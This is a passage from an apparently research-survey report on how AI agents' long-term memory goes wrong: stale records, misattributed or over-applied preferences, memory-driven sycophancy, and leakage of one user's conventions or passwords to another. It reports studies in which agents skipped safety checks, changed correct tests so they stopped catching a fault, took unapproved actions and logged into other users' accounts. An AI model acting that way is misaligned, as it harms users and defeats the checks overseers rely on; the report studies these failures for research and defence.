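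Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that the weak model was a large part of the problem. They ran CUPMEM with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 knock-on scenarios, and it applied 75% of the changes unprompted and scored 80.6% overall. This took about two million tokens per scenario, compared with about 217,000 for the methods that used the fewest. *TRACE* scored 58.9% on the same scenarios with a quarter of CUPMEM's tokens. It waits until an agent returns to the task, then searches for events during the absence that might have undermined each old memory.

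The highest score on knock-on changes in that study was 89%, for Gemini 3 Flash with TRACE's checks. The same model scored 70% with the best of the simpler methods. These scores can't be compared with the original ones, because Xiong and colleagues changed the task. In their version, one agent left a team, four others altered the shared information, and the first agent came back. This version was probably easier, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger and newer model, averaged only 46% on knock-on changes in the original.

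### Recording what depends on what

CUPMEM has to guess which old records a piece of news might affect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, instead store links between memories, so that a change to one leads to those that rest on it. Each memory has one of four states. For Ana, the system would work like this after the colleague leaves:

| Memory | Link to the memory above | New state |
|---|---|---|
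| A finance colleague presents the figures | None | Superseded |
| The short deck leaves the figures out | Supported by it | Needs verification |
| The slides planned for Monday have no figures | Used it | Historical only |
| Ana presents to the sales team on Mondays | None | Active |

When answering questions about the present, PACMI favours new evidence and active memories and gives superseded memories the lowest priority. It reverses this order for questions about the past. It also checks each question for outdated assumptions before the model answers.

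In Wang and colleagues' test of 300 questions about 100 cases, PACMI answered 99% correctly. The best comparison system got 90%, and the whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact. The links contributed less to PACMI's accuracy than these results suggest. Without the step that traces them, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$). Removing the check for outdated assumptions lowered accuracy to 83%.

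The links had little chance to matter in this test because each case had only six old memories and the model could see five entries at a time, nearly always including the new evidence. Following links might matter more with years of notes. But Wang and colleagues supplied the links by hand, while an agent would have to work them out from conversation. The "reason" field in Ana's record is a link of this kind.

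When a memory changes, marking the memories derived from it as "needs verification" is more sensible than discarding them. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) counted 2,047 derived records in one set of tests, but only 608 stale ones. An agent that discarded everything derived from a changed memory would lose a lot of good information.

A system that rewrote old memories in place found every directly outdated memory but answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had erased the old values. PACMI kept the old values and answered all of these questions correctly.

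### Checking the reply

Sun and He leave the memory as it is and check the agent's draft before the user sees it. A common way to check a draft is to list its claims and compare them with the evidence. This works poorly for advice. If the user has moved away from Seattle, a list of weekend ideas for the city may never state that the user lives there, so there is no false claim to find. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it caught the outdated assumption in 88% of replies to direct questions and in all replies to questions that assumed the old information was still true, but in only 38% of replies to open-ended requests.

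To describe what such a check misses, let $\text{Dep}(d)$ be the set of attributes that a draft $d$ depends on. An attribute belongs to the set if changing its value would change the substance of the draft, whether or not the draft mentions it. If $C$ is the set of attributes that have changed, the checker needs to find

$$\text{Dep}(d) \cap C$$

Checking only stated claims covers just part of $\text{Dep}(d)$, so Sun and He's system, StateAuditor, also starts from $C$. It lists what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft fits the current value in each case. A model proposing a change must quote both the old and the new statement. Ordinary code then checks that both quotations appear in the stored history and that the new one is later. If the draft needs rewriting, another model call does this.

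With this system, Claude Sonnet 5's score on STALE rose from 39.5% to 73.6%. An earlier version without the quoted changes scored 68.6%. A version with the same evidence and number of model calls, but no quoted changes, scored 69.2%, so listing the changes seems to help beyond the effect of extra computing. Unprompted use of changes to the same matter rose from 63.5% to 80.5%, and unprompted use of knock-on changes rose from 49% to 75.5%.

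The code can't check whether the later statement really replaces the earlier one, so the model that proposes the change has to judge this. When Sun and He gave the code 290 pairs in which the later statement didn't replace the earlier one, it accepted all of them. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, StateAuditor didn't improve accuracy.

Sun and He also measured false alarms, which STALE doesn't measure. When nothing relevant had changed, the full system still rewrote 80% of replies, mostly to add a question for the user. Three families of language models rated more than half of these questions unnecessary, though no human readers judged them. A version that could only make repairs rewrote 3% of these replies and still scored 72.3% on STALE. Ana would probably prefer this version because it wouldn't ask her each week whether the short deck still has five slides.

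### From facts to conventions

All of these tests concern facts about a user or a situation, such as where she lives or which hotel is full. CUPMEM has slots for areas such as health, work and preferences, but none for the meaning of an agreed phrase. An agent could easily add one, but inferring that the meaning is out of date is harder. General knowledge is enough to work out that a broken leg rules out cycling, but only Ana's history with the agent connects a colleague's farewell to the contents of five slides. A model that is excellent at STALE could therefore still miss the connection if the agent had stored the convention without its reason.

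A convention also doesn't become false just because circumstances change. The cyclist can't ride to work, whatever he and the agent have agreed, but after the finance colleague leaves, "the short deck" still means whatever Ana and the agent use it to mean. She might add the figures to the deck, or she might send them separately and keep the five slides unchanged. The colleague's departure is a good reason to doubt the record, but what Ana does with the next set of slides is better evidence of what the phrase now means.

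For the same reason, training an agent to challenge every assumption in a request would be a mistake. In STALE, a question that assumes the old state is meant to mislead the agent. But if Ana asks for "the short deck, same as always", her wording is evidence that the convention still holds, because she is one of the two partners who decide what the phrase means.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, come closest to testing conventions. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. They class 40 of the arrangements as conventions, 80 as preferences and 40 as delegated tasks. In one version of each scenario, the user accepts the arrangement but explicitly changes it in a later conversation, for example by telling the assistant to ask before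 accepting invitations. The assistant should then follow the new arrangement.

Agents with the full history followed the revised arrangement 74% of the time, averaged over four small models. When a memory system replaced the full history, they did so between 40% and 59% of the time, depending on which of four systems they used. With one of these systems, MemOS, the rate was 52%, although MemOS had scored 75% with one of the models on a standard test of updated facts. The two tests differ in more than their subject, but a good score on updated facts doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow a revised arrangement.

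Chen and colleagues also examined the memories of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each running on two models. After an arrangement changed, Hermes still held the old version in 27% of cases with one model and 47% with the other. OpenJarvis held the old version in 1% of cases or fewer and had usually stored the new one, but it acted correctly in only 63% of cases with one model and 49% with the other. An agent can therefore store a change to an arrangement and still fail to act on it, as also happens with facts.

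These changes were all explicit, so they should have been the easiest kind to handle. Chen and colleagues don't report separate scores for the 40 conventions, and their examples are about how to do something, not what a phrase means. A closer test of Ana's situation would have a user start using a private phrase differently without saying so, and measure how many uses it takes before the agent adopts the new meaning.

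## When does an agent get a user's preferences wrong?

A memory can also be wrong from the day the agent stores it. Suppose Ana asks for a one-page report because she has a flight to catch, and the agent notes "Ana prefers one-page documents". She has never had that preference, so the agent has misattributed it to her, and correcting the note would solve the problem. In over-personalisation, the agent applies a correct note where it doesn't belong, so correcting the note wouldn't help. For example, Ana does like slides with little text, but she could get into trouble if the agent therefore cut the exclusions from a contract summary.

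### Preferences the user never had

An agent can misattribute a preference in at least four ways (the examples are made up):

| Mistake | What happens | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| One-off request taken as standing | Ana asks for one page because she has a flight to catch | "Prefers one-page documents" |
| Someone else's remark | She pastes in a message in which Ben complains about pie charts | "Dislikes pie charts" |
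| Stereotype | She mentions that she works with a sales team | "Likes bold, upbeat language" |
| Silence taken as consent | The agent offers to send drafts to clients itself from now on, and she changes the subject | "Send drafts to clients without asking" |

Agents easily turn one-off requests into standing rules. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask, and the agent then wrote a note for later sessions. Across five Claude models, 69 to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule. A judge model compared 599 notes with the original instructions and rated 93% of the notes as broader.

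Some of the users' wording encouraged agents to treat a request as a standing goal, since "you don't need to keep asking me" could well refer to the future. In another version, the user said "you should prioritize speed here", which limits the request to the task at hand. The judge still classed 77 to 99% of the notes from that version as standing goals, and only 32 of 575 tied the request to that task.

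Silence is harder to interpret, because people often accept a proposal without saying so. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users implicitly accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals and didn't take up another 24%. If Ana carries on after the agent offers to send drafts to clients, her next message may show that she understood the offer, but not that she agreed to it.

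In Chen and colleagues' scenarios, agents were more likely to carry out an action if they had proposed it earlier and the user had ignored the proposal than if nobody had proposed it. With the whole history in context, the difference was 23 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. When Hermes and OpenJarvis, the two complete agents in the study, stored an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100% of the time. An agent that later reads such a note can't tell from it that the idea was its own, so the mistake could become permanent.

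### How often are inferred preferences wrong?

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 65 people. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how well each memory followed from the user's history. By its ratings, 77% repeated or paraphrased what the user had written, 14% were logical inferences, 5% had weak support and 4% had none.

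About one memory in eleven was therefore doubtful, but that figure covers memories of every kind, not only preferences. Some memories with no apparent support may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see, and the researchers didn't ask users whether the memories were true. When one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". GPT-4o rated this as weakly supported, although it is probably right. Conversely, GPT-4o might accept "Prefers one-page documents" as a paraphrase of what Ana wrote, even if it misstates her preference.

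The audit is less informative about details that describe someone other than the user. One user asked ChatGPT to give somebody, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation, and ChatGPT saved the new occupation to memory. The memory was accurate because it included the character's name, but a later summary that dropped the name could wrongly attribute the occupation to the user.

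A model can do much worse when it has to guess something the user may never have discussed. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students and had two models infer each student's political views. Of the students, 71% rated GPT-4.1 Mini's understanding of their views as at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's. Ana's taste in slides is probably easier to infer than her politics. The ratings don't show whether the wrong guesses came from stereotypes or from too little evidence.

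Users can more easily correct an agent's guesses about their preferences if they can see where the guesses came from. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants used the chat messages behind an inference to tell whether the model had misread the context or made something up. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that people also want to control where a memory applies. One interviewee wanted "to use this part of the memory and not other parts".

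### Notes that are too broad and notes that agents stretch

An agent may use a memory in the wrong place because the note is too broad, or because it stretches a note that was accurate. Liang and colleagues separate these cases formally. Let $\text{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the original conversation $H$ justifies a behaviour, $\text{sc}(m)$ the situations that the memory $m$ covers as written, and $\text{sc}_\pi(m)$ the situations in which the agent actually acts on it. The agent makes a mistake in any situation $x$ for which

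$$x \in \text{sc}_\pi(m) \setminus \text{sc}(H)$$

If $x$ is also in $\text{sc}(m)$, the agent followed a note that was too broad. If it isn't, the agent stretched the note to a case it doesn't cover. A word-for-word transcript covers exactly the cases the conversation did, so any mistake an agent makes with one must come from stretching it.

To see which cause matters more, Liang and colleagues gave agents either their own notes from the coding chores or the transcripts. The agents then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as a large payment to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With transcripts they did so 10 to 60% of the time, and with notes 35 to 81%, so both causes play a part. The judge's ratings of how broad the notes were didn't consistently predict which ones led to unsafe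 actions.

Another experiment tested whether agents would misapply a way of working, and nearly all the errors occurred when they used notes. Agents first spent ten sessions correctly updating software tests that had gone out of date. They then met tests that were correct and had caught a real fault. In 82% of runs with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed these tests so that they no longer caught the fault, compared with 1% of runs with transcripts and 3% with no memory. Notes like "when a test disagrees, update the test" leave out the reason for the earlier updates, which was that those tests were out of date.

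### Bringing up memories that don't belong

Even an accurate note about a user's preferences can do harm when an assistant applies it to an unrelated question. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compares answers to the same question with and without a note in memory that the user prefers short, simple answers. With the note, assistants sometimes left out information the user needed for a decision, without saying so. Similarly, an assistant that remembers Ana's preference for slides with little text could leave out the contract exclusions without telling her.

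Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested how often this sort of thing happens with 1,700 questions for 20 simulated users. They took the users' histories from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations between two speakers, and treated one speaker as the user. The questions cover three problems:

- **Irrelevance (418 questions):** The agent brings up personal details that the question doesn't call for. In 100 of these questions, the topic resembles one of the user's interests but has nothing to do with it.
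- **Repetition (882):** The agent gives similar answers to different questions about the same interest.
- **Sycophancy (400):** The agent agrees with a false fact, takes the user's side in a moral dispute regardless of the circumstances, or confirms a memory that doesn't exist.

Across six models, adding a memory system lowered the average score by 26 to 61%. On questions where the user's personal details were entirely irrelevant, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 78 with simple retrieval, and 38 with MemU, which also summarises what it stores. Some of this decline was inevitable, since a model without memories has no personal details to bring up. Memory systems weren't the only reason models accepted false memories. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 at rejecting them without a memory system, and 14 to 17 with one.

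Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems retrieved entries even for questions that had nothing to do with the user, and the models then gave those entries too much attention. After adjusting for length, the retrieved memories got more than twice as much attention as the user's question. As in the study of attention in Qwen models, this pattern suggests what went wrong but doesn't prove it.

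In *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the irrelevant memories come from another area of the user's life. Of its 500 samples, 200 test this leakage, 200 test whether the model agrees with a stored belief when it should answer objectively, and 100 test whether it uses a memory that really is helpful. Each sample supplies between 4 and 16 memories. The table shows failure rates for some of the 18 models:

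| Model | Leakage between areas of life | Agreement with stored beliefs | Useful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates would greatly overstate how often Ana should expect trouble. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for samples that made models fail. They also gave each model three tries at each leakage and agreement sample, and counted the sample as failed if any answer was bad. If tries were independent, a model that failed 22% of tries would fail about 53% of samples. The comparison between models is more useful. GPT-4o leaked little but missed many useful memories, while Claude Opus 4.5 missed hardly any and leaked only slightly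 more.

### Deciding how much a preference should count

A preference can also deserve some influence without determining the whole answer. In January 2026, Feng, Gan and colleagues, in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, published RPEval, in which a model must decide whether to ignore a preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. For Ana's liking for little text, the right choice might be:

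- **Ignore:** She asks for a summary of a contract.
- **Support:** She asks for ideas for a team workshop, where sparse slides could be one suggestion among several.
- **Dominate:** She asks for slides for her own talk.

The test set contains 953 pairs of a preference and a request. Even though the prompt told models to judge whether each preference applied, they were bad at ignoring one:

| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
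|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their figures don't fit this well, because the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. When a case involved several preferences, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, while the models did so 2 to 6% of the time.

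In RPEval, the model has to tell different preferences apart. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) instead keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the circumstances. It contains 1,227 pairs of situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one situation of each pair. Eight models from 2026 first chose among four ready-made replies, then wrote their own.

One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. The intended answer is the hand-poured coffee if the user has enough credit, and ordinary coffee if the credit covers only the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the intended answer from a list in both cases, but when it wrote its own answer to the low-credit case, it advised skipping the urn and looking for another shop later. It is debatable whether that advice is wrong, because someone who drinks only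 one kind of coffee might well rather wait.

The overall results are harder to explain away. Lu and colleagues measured selectivity as

$$\Delta = \text{use where it belongs} - \text{use where it doesn't}$$

A model that always or never uses the preference scores 0. When choosing replies from a list, seven of the eight models scored between 51 and 65 points, and Grok 4.6 scored 18. When writing their own replies, the models used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92% of pairs and got both replies right in 4 to 18%. These percentages exclude pairs in which a model hedged by offering both options, which Ana might sometimes find helpful. The models could often pick the right reply but seldom wrote one, perhaps because the list included the option of setting the preference aside.

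### How memory encourages agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. It can happen within one conversation, but memory lets a user's mistaken belief influence answers even when the question doesn't mention it. When Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a user's mistaken recollection before factual questions in *MemSyco-Bench*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56% to 40%.

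A memory system can make an agent more likely to adopt a user's mistake by saving what the user said but not the correction. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) simulated conversations in which users expressed misconceptions, then tested models on related questions. It measured how often a model that would have been right without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation in context, and 41.2% with memories extracted from it by a system called Mem0. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

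In a further test on moral questions, the result with Mem0 was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). If the user then admitted the mistake, the figure fell to 6.9%. Mem0 had apparently recorded little beyond the user's side of the conversation. This also helped when users had been right and the model would otherwise have been wrong, as memories then led it to the right moral answer 72 to 87% of the time.

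Memories of how a user wants to be treated can also affect an agent's judgement. In a study by Liang and colleagues, some users described a painful event and asked for kindness. With notes from those conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the weaker of two poems 84% of the time when the user had supposedly written it, up from 52.5%. Other users said that overly lenient feedback had hurt them and asked for rigour. With notes from their conversations, the same model reported flaws in 64.5% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory. The agent became too kind or too harsh because it treated a request from one conversation as a rule for judging all later work.

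Results from real users vary more between models. When Jain and colleagues added memory profiles based on their students' conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45% more likely to give overly agreeable personal advice and Claude Sonnet 4 33% more likely. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

### How a wrong assumption can confirm itself

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that Ana prefers short reports. It offers her two short versions and she picks one. Her choice reveals nothing about length, so the figure should stay at 60%. But the agent might treat the choice as if a long version had also been available. If it assumes that people who prefer short reports would pick a short one 90% of the time and others 30%, its estimate becomes

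$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.82$$

After three such choices the agent is 98% sure, although Ana has never had the chance to disagree. (The numbers are made up.) A question like "Shall I put the detail in an appendix, since you prefer short reports?" has the same problem. If she answers "yes, an appendix is fine", she has agreed to the appendix but may not have noticed the assumption that she prefers short reports. Brennan's experiments showed that people readily adopt a computer's words, so even if Ana later says "the short version", that is weak evidence of her preference.

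Researchers have tested parts of this loop. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) uses 1,600 tasks to study what happens after an agent accepts a user's claim. In one task, the user insists that it is never right to throw belongings away. The agent can save this as guidance and rely on it in a later chat, where it can't see the original conversation. Dash and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's earlier memories influenced later ones, because the wording of new memories overlapped more with the user's history when that history included memories from past conversations (84% against 70%). However, adding any text to the history gives more chances for words to match.

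Ana could break the loop if the agent sometimes offered her a long version as well. If she still picked the short one, her choice would be evidence that she prefers it.

### Missing a preference that matters

An agent could avoid all these mistakes by ignoring its memories, but then Ana would have to explain "the short deck" every time. Failing to use a relevant preference is also an error, called under-personalisation, and not every benchmark detects it:

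| Benchmark | Tests use of a memory where it doesn't belong | Tests failure to use a relevant one |
|---|---|---|
| OP-Bench | Yes | No; the researchers used LoCoMo's questions to test recall separately |
| PersistBench | Yes | Yes, with separate samples |
| RPEval | Yes | Yes, with different preferences for similar requests |
| PairPref | Yes | Yes, with the same preference and request |
| MemSyco-Bench | Yes | Yes, in two of its five tasks |

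Testing both matters because many fixes reduce one error by increasing the other:

| Fix | Misuse of memories | Use of relevant memories |
|---|---|---|
| Supply only memories that are at least 60% similar to the request (PersistBench) | Leakage falls from 50% to 0%, agreement with stored beliefs from 88% to 14% | Failures rise from 20% to 97% |
| Have a second model select the memories (PersistBench) | Leakage falls from 50% to 31%, agreement hardly changes | Failures rise from 19% to 27% |
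| Check or condense memories before answering (OP-Bench) | Scores improve by up to 20% | Recall falls by up to 8.5% |
| Tell the model that a true preference may not apply (PairPref, choosing replies) | Claude Opus 5's misuse falls from 11.5% to 3.6% | Seven of eight models use preferences less where they belong |

Similarity is a poor filter because a memory can be on topic and still not apply. In PairPref, a relevance filter marked the preference as relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs. The stricter instruction had less effect when models wrote their own replies. The five models tested this way still used the preference in both situations in 54 to 85.5% of pairs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, which fell from 71% to 54%, and the share of pairs in which it got both replies right rose from 18% to 27%.

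Feng and colleagues try to work out from the user's wording whether a preference applies. Their method compares possible intentions $i$, given the request $q$ and the memories $m$:

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\, P(i \mid m)$$

The last term is how likely this user is to have the intention, and the one before it is how likely the user would be to phrase the request this way with that intention. For example, a user who likes strong rhythms would be unlikely to ask for audio to fall asleep to if she wanted dance music. The method reduced the severity of errors by 26% compared with the best alternative prompt, with only a small increase in under-personalisation. It also reportedly resolved about 80% of failures from a commercial assistant. On those cases it handled 83% of the preferences correctly, but an ordinary prompt already handled 55% correctly, and reminding the model to judge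 relevance lowered that to 24%.

Better records may avoid the trade-off because they give the model more information to judge by without removing memories. When Bensal and colleagues included the assistant's side of the conversation, or summarised the whole exchange, sycophancy fell substantially and factual recall was at least as good as before. Chen and colleagues added a ledger of who had proposed each arrangement, whether the user had accepted it, and where it applied. They also added a check before any consequential action. With one memory system, unauthorised actions fell from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. Both models also became better at acting when the user had agreed and asking when she hadn't, though they still got at least one of the two wrong in about half the cases or more.

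The ledger also helped with scope, which is often part of a convention. In some of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, the user accepts an arrangement only for a particular situation, so the agent should act in that situation and ask in others. Even with the full history, the best of four models did both in only 43% of cases. In a separate comparison, DeepSeek did both in 57% of cases with the ledger and 37% without it, given the same rules and access to the original conversation. For Qwen, the difference could have been due to chance.

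## How do one user's conventions reach another user?

A note can be up to date, correct and suited to the task, and still cause trouble if the agent uses it for the wrong person. For example, an agent may have correctly noted that when Ana asks for a short deck, she means five slides with no revenue figures. If the agent uses that note when Ben asks for a short deck, he may not get what he wanted.

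The harm can be a disclosure, if Ben learns something that Ana hadn't told him. It can be a wrong action, like the missing figures. Or it can be a confusing reply, as when the agent asks Ben whether he wants "the usual five slides" and he has no idea what it means. Ana's conventions could reach him in at least five ways (the examples are made up):

| Route | Example | Most likely harm |
|---|---|---|
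| Pooled memory store | A search for Ben's request brings up Ana's note | Disclosure, or a wrong action if the agent follows the note |
| Team agent with shared state | Ana explains her phrase in the team's workspace, and the agent applies it to Ben's next request there | Wrong action |
| Lesson generalised to everyone | The agent concludes that short presentations leave out financial figures | Wrong action |
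| Several people on one account | Ben borrows Ana's login | Disclosure and wrong actions |
| Group conversation | The agent tells Ana and Ben that "the short deck" is ready | Confusing reply |

People can also exploit these routes deliberately, for instance by planting instructions in a shared memory, but nobody in the cases below intends harm. Research on these routes is recent. Most tests of agents' memory still assume a single user, as Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GateMem*.

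### One memory store for many users

A company can keep everyone's notes in one database and search it for each request. Ana's note about "the short deck" closely matches Ben's request, so a similarity search will probably find it unless the software also checks whose note it is. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study with simulated users in which Mudgal and colleagues traced disclosures to this kind of pooled search. Giving each user a separate store, filtering the search by recorded owner, or checking who owned the results was each enough to prevent disclosure by this route.

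These measures are simple, but programmers have to apply them everywhere. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports tests in which a system called AgentMemory failed to keep users apart. According to a later bug report, the system's shared search function did not filter memories by the agent they belonged to. The software also has to identify which user is making a request. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, describe a bug in which agents used their own identifier in place of the user's, which mixed up users when several trials ran at once.

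Retrieving another user's note doesn't always do harm, because the agent may ignore it. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, measured how often agents act on such notes. They used passwords, since it is easy to check whose account an agent has entered, and a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They split the risk into three steps:

$$\Pr[S] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[B \mid E] \times \Pr[S \mid B]$$

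Here $E$ means that another user's password reaches the agent's context, $B$ means that the agent acts in that user's account, and $S$ means that the account changes as a result.

When all 763 stored logins were in one pool, the search returned somebody else's password for 85% of the apps that a task required. But DeepSeek Flash rarely acted in the wrong account. It did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

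Agents did much worse when the only password in memory for an app belonged to someone else but was recorded as the user's. All seven models then used it in 80 to 94% of runs. Adding the user's own password next to it cut misuse from 31 of 35 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and 0 for Claude Sonnet 5. Ben is in this riskier position, because he has never defined "short deck" and Ana's note may be the only one about it.

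The wording of the note also made a large difference. This table shows how many of 35 runs ended up in the wrong account for four of the models:

| How the memory presents the other user's password | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own record, no owner named | 31 | 31 | 28 | 28 |
| The same record, with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
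| A note on an earlier session, no owner named | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| A note on an earlier session "for" the named owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the records name the password's owner. Across all seven models and both sets of tasks, adding the name reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. A general instruction to use only the requester's own passwords helped much less. With that instruction but no owner named, DeepSeek still misused passwords in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 25.

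So and colleagues designed the test to be risky, so it doesn't show how often agents misuse passwords in practice. The records in the first two rows even included an invitation for the agent to log in with them. The effect of naming the owner is convincing, but it may be weaker for conventions. A password obviously belongs to one person, whereas an agent that reads "for Ana, the short deck means five slides" could reasonably suspect her colleague means the same.

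### A team agent with shared state

Some agents serve a whole team and keep one shared history. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one member's convention stays in that history. In their opening example, a user asks an agent how many patients there were "last year" and explains that she means the past 12 months, which the agent stores. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the figure for the past 12 months with no sign that anything is wrong.

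The researchers wrote 34 conventions of this sort. Some gave a term a special meaning, some set a rule for processing data, such as rounding costs, and others set a way of working. The researchers used two kinds of agent, both running on GPT-4o. One answered questions about two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, and reused stored questions and the code that had answered them. The other worked in a simulated Slack workspace, where it could see every user's messages.

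They then gave the agent up to three related tasks from other users for each convention, choosing only tasks that it could do correctly without the convention in its history. The table shows how often the convention changed the result:

| | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special meaning of a term | 59% | 89% | 83% |
| Rule for processing data | 69% | 67% | 20% |
| Way of working | 44% | 64% | 67% |
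| All conventions | 60% | 71% | 57% |
| All conventions, after cleaning the records | 41% | 33% | 6% |

In one Slack case, a user accepted the agent's explanation that the #general channel was for official announcements. Another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. #general had the most members, but the agent posted the survey in #random, which halved the number of people who would see it.

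The percentages don't show how often this would happen in an ordinary office, because Yang and colleagues wrote each convention to cause an error they could check and paired it with tasks it was likely to affect. GPT-4o is also an old model. But chance can't explain much of the Slack result, since the rate fell to 6% without the conventions.

A language model rewrote each record before storage to remove personal preferences, special meanings and local procedures. This worked well in Slack, where the history was only text. In the hospital databases, the rewriting removed the sentence that stated a convention but left the code that carried it out, and the agent copied the code. Similarly, if Ana's agent deletes the note about "the short deck" but keeps her five slides as a template, Ben may still get slides without revenue figures.

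Users would have had trouble noticing many of the errors. In eICU, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers. In MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated structure, 41% of failures produced no answer at all, so the user could see that something had gone wrong.

### Lessons generalised from one user to everyone

An agent can also turn one person's habits into a rule for all its users. This can easily happen during consolidation, because a summary can omit which person a note applied to as easily as it can omit which task.

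*Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a simple case in which a memory system let one user read facts from another's notes. When the system extracted facts from a user's notes, it left each new fact's owner field blank, and it treated a blank owner as permission for everyone to read. Bob could therefore read in the extracted facts that Alice was meeting Mallory at three o'clock. The developers found the error before it affected any outside users and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner from the original note to the new fact.

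Copying the owner from a note to a lesson is harder when the lesson draws on several people's notes. Suppose Ana and two colleagues have each asked for presentations without financial figures, for different reasons. A lesson that combines their requests has three owners. Ben isn't one of them, but the agent may well have written the lesson to help people like him.

A privacy check wouldn't catch this either, because "Short presentations leave out financial figures" reveals nothing about Ana. The convention would still be wrong for Ben, and applying it to him would be the same mistake as full pooling.

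### Several people on one account

Families, friends and colleagues sometimes share a subscription. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants built for one person that ended up involving others. People who shared an account could see each other's questions and the assistant's answers. Some users responded by leaving out sensitive details, deleting their history or moving to a private account. In some cases, private questions about a disagreement later led to a confrontation between the people involved.

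Assistants in homes, care settings and cars also linked one person's history to another person and personalised their replies wrongly. Separate stores and owner labels don't help here, because the software records everything under the account holder's name. To test the effect of a wrong label, So and colleagues named the current user as the owner of somebody else's password. Even with the wording that had worked best, DeepSeek used the password in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19.

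The agent can also mistakenly apply Ben's conventions to Ana if he borrows her account. Suppose he asks for a short deck, rejects the five slides, and asks for ten with revenue figures. The agent could conclude that Ana has changed what she means by "short deck" and send her Ben's version the following week.

A voice assistant can try to recognise who is speaking and keep a profile for each person, although it may mix up people with similar voices. Chen and colleagues found that researchers had tested such profiles, but not in cases where members of a household or team use the same expression to mean different things.

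### Group conversations

In a group chat, the agent usually knows who wrote each message, but it also has to use that knowledge to interpret the message. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated workplace discussions written by GPT-5. Each question comes from a particular group member, and the right answer can depend on who is asking.

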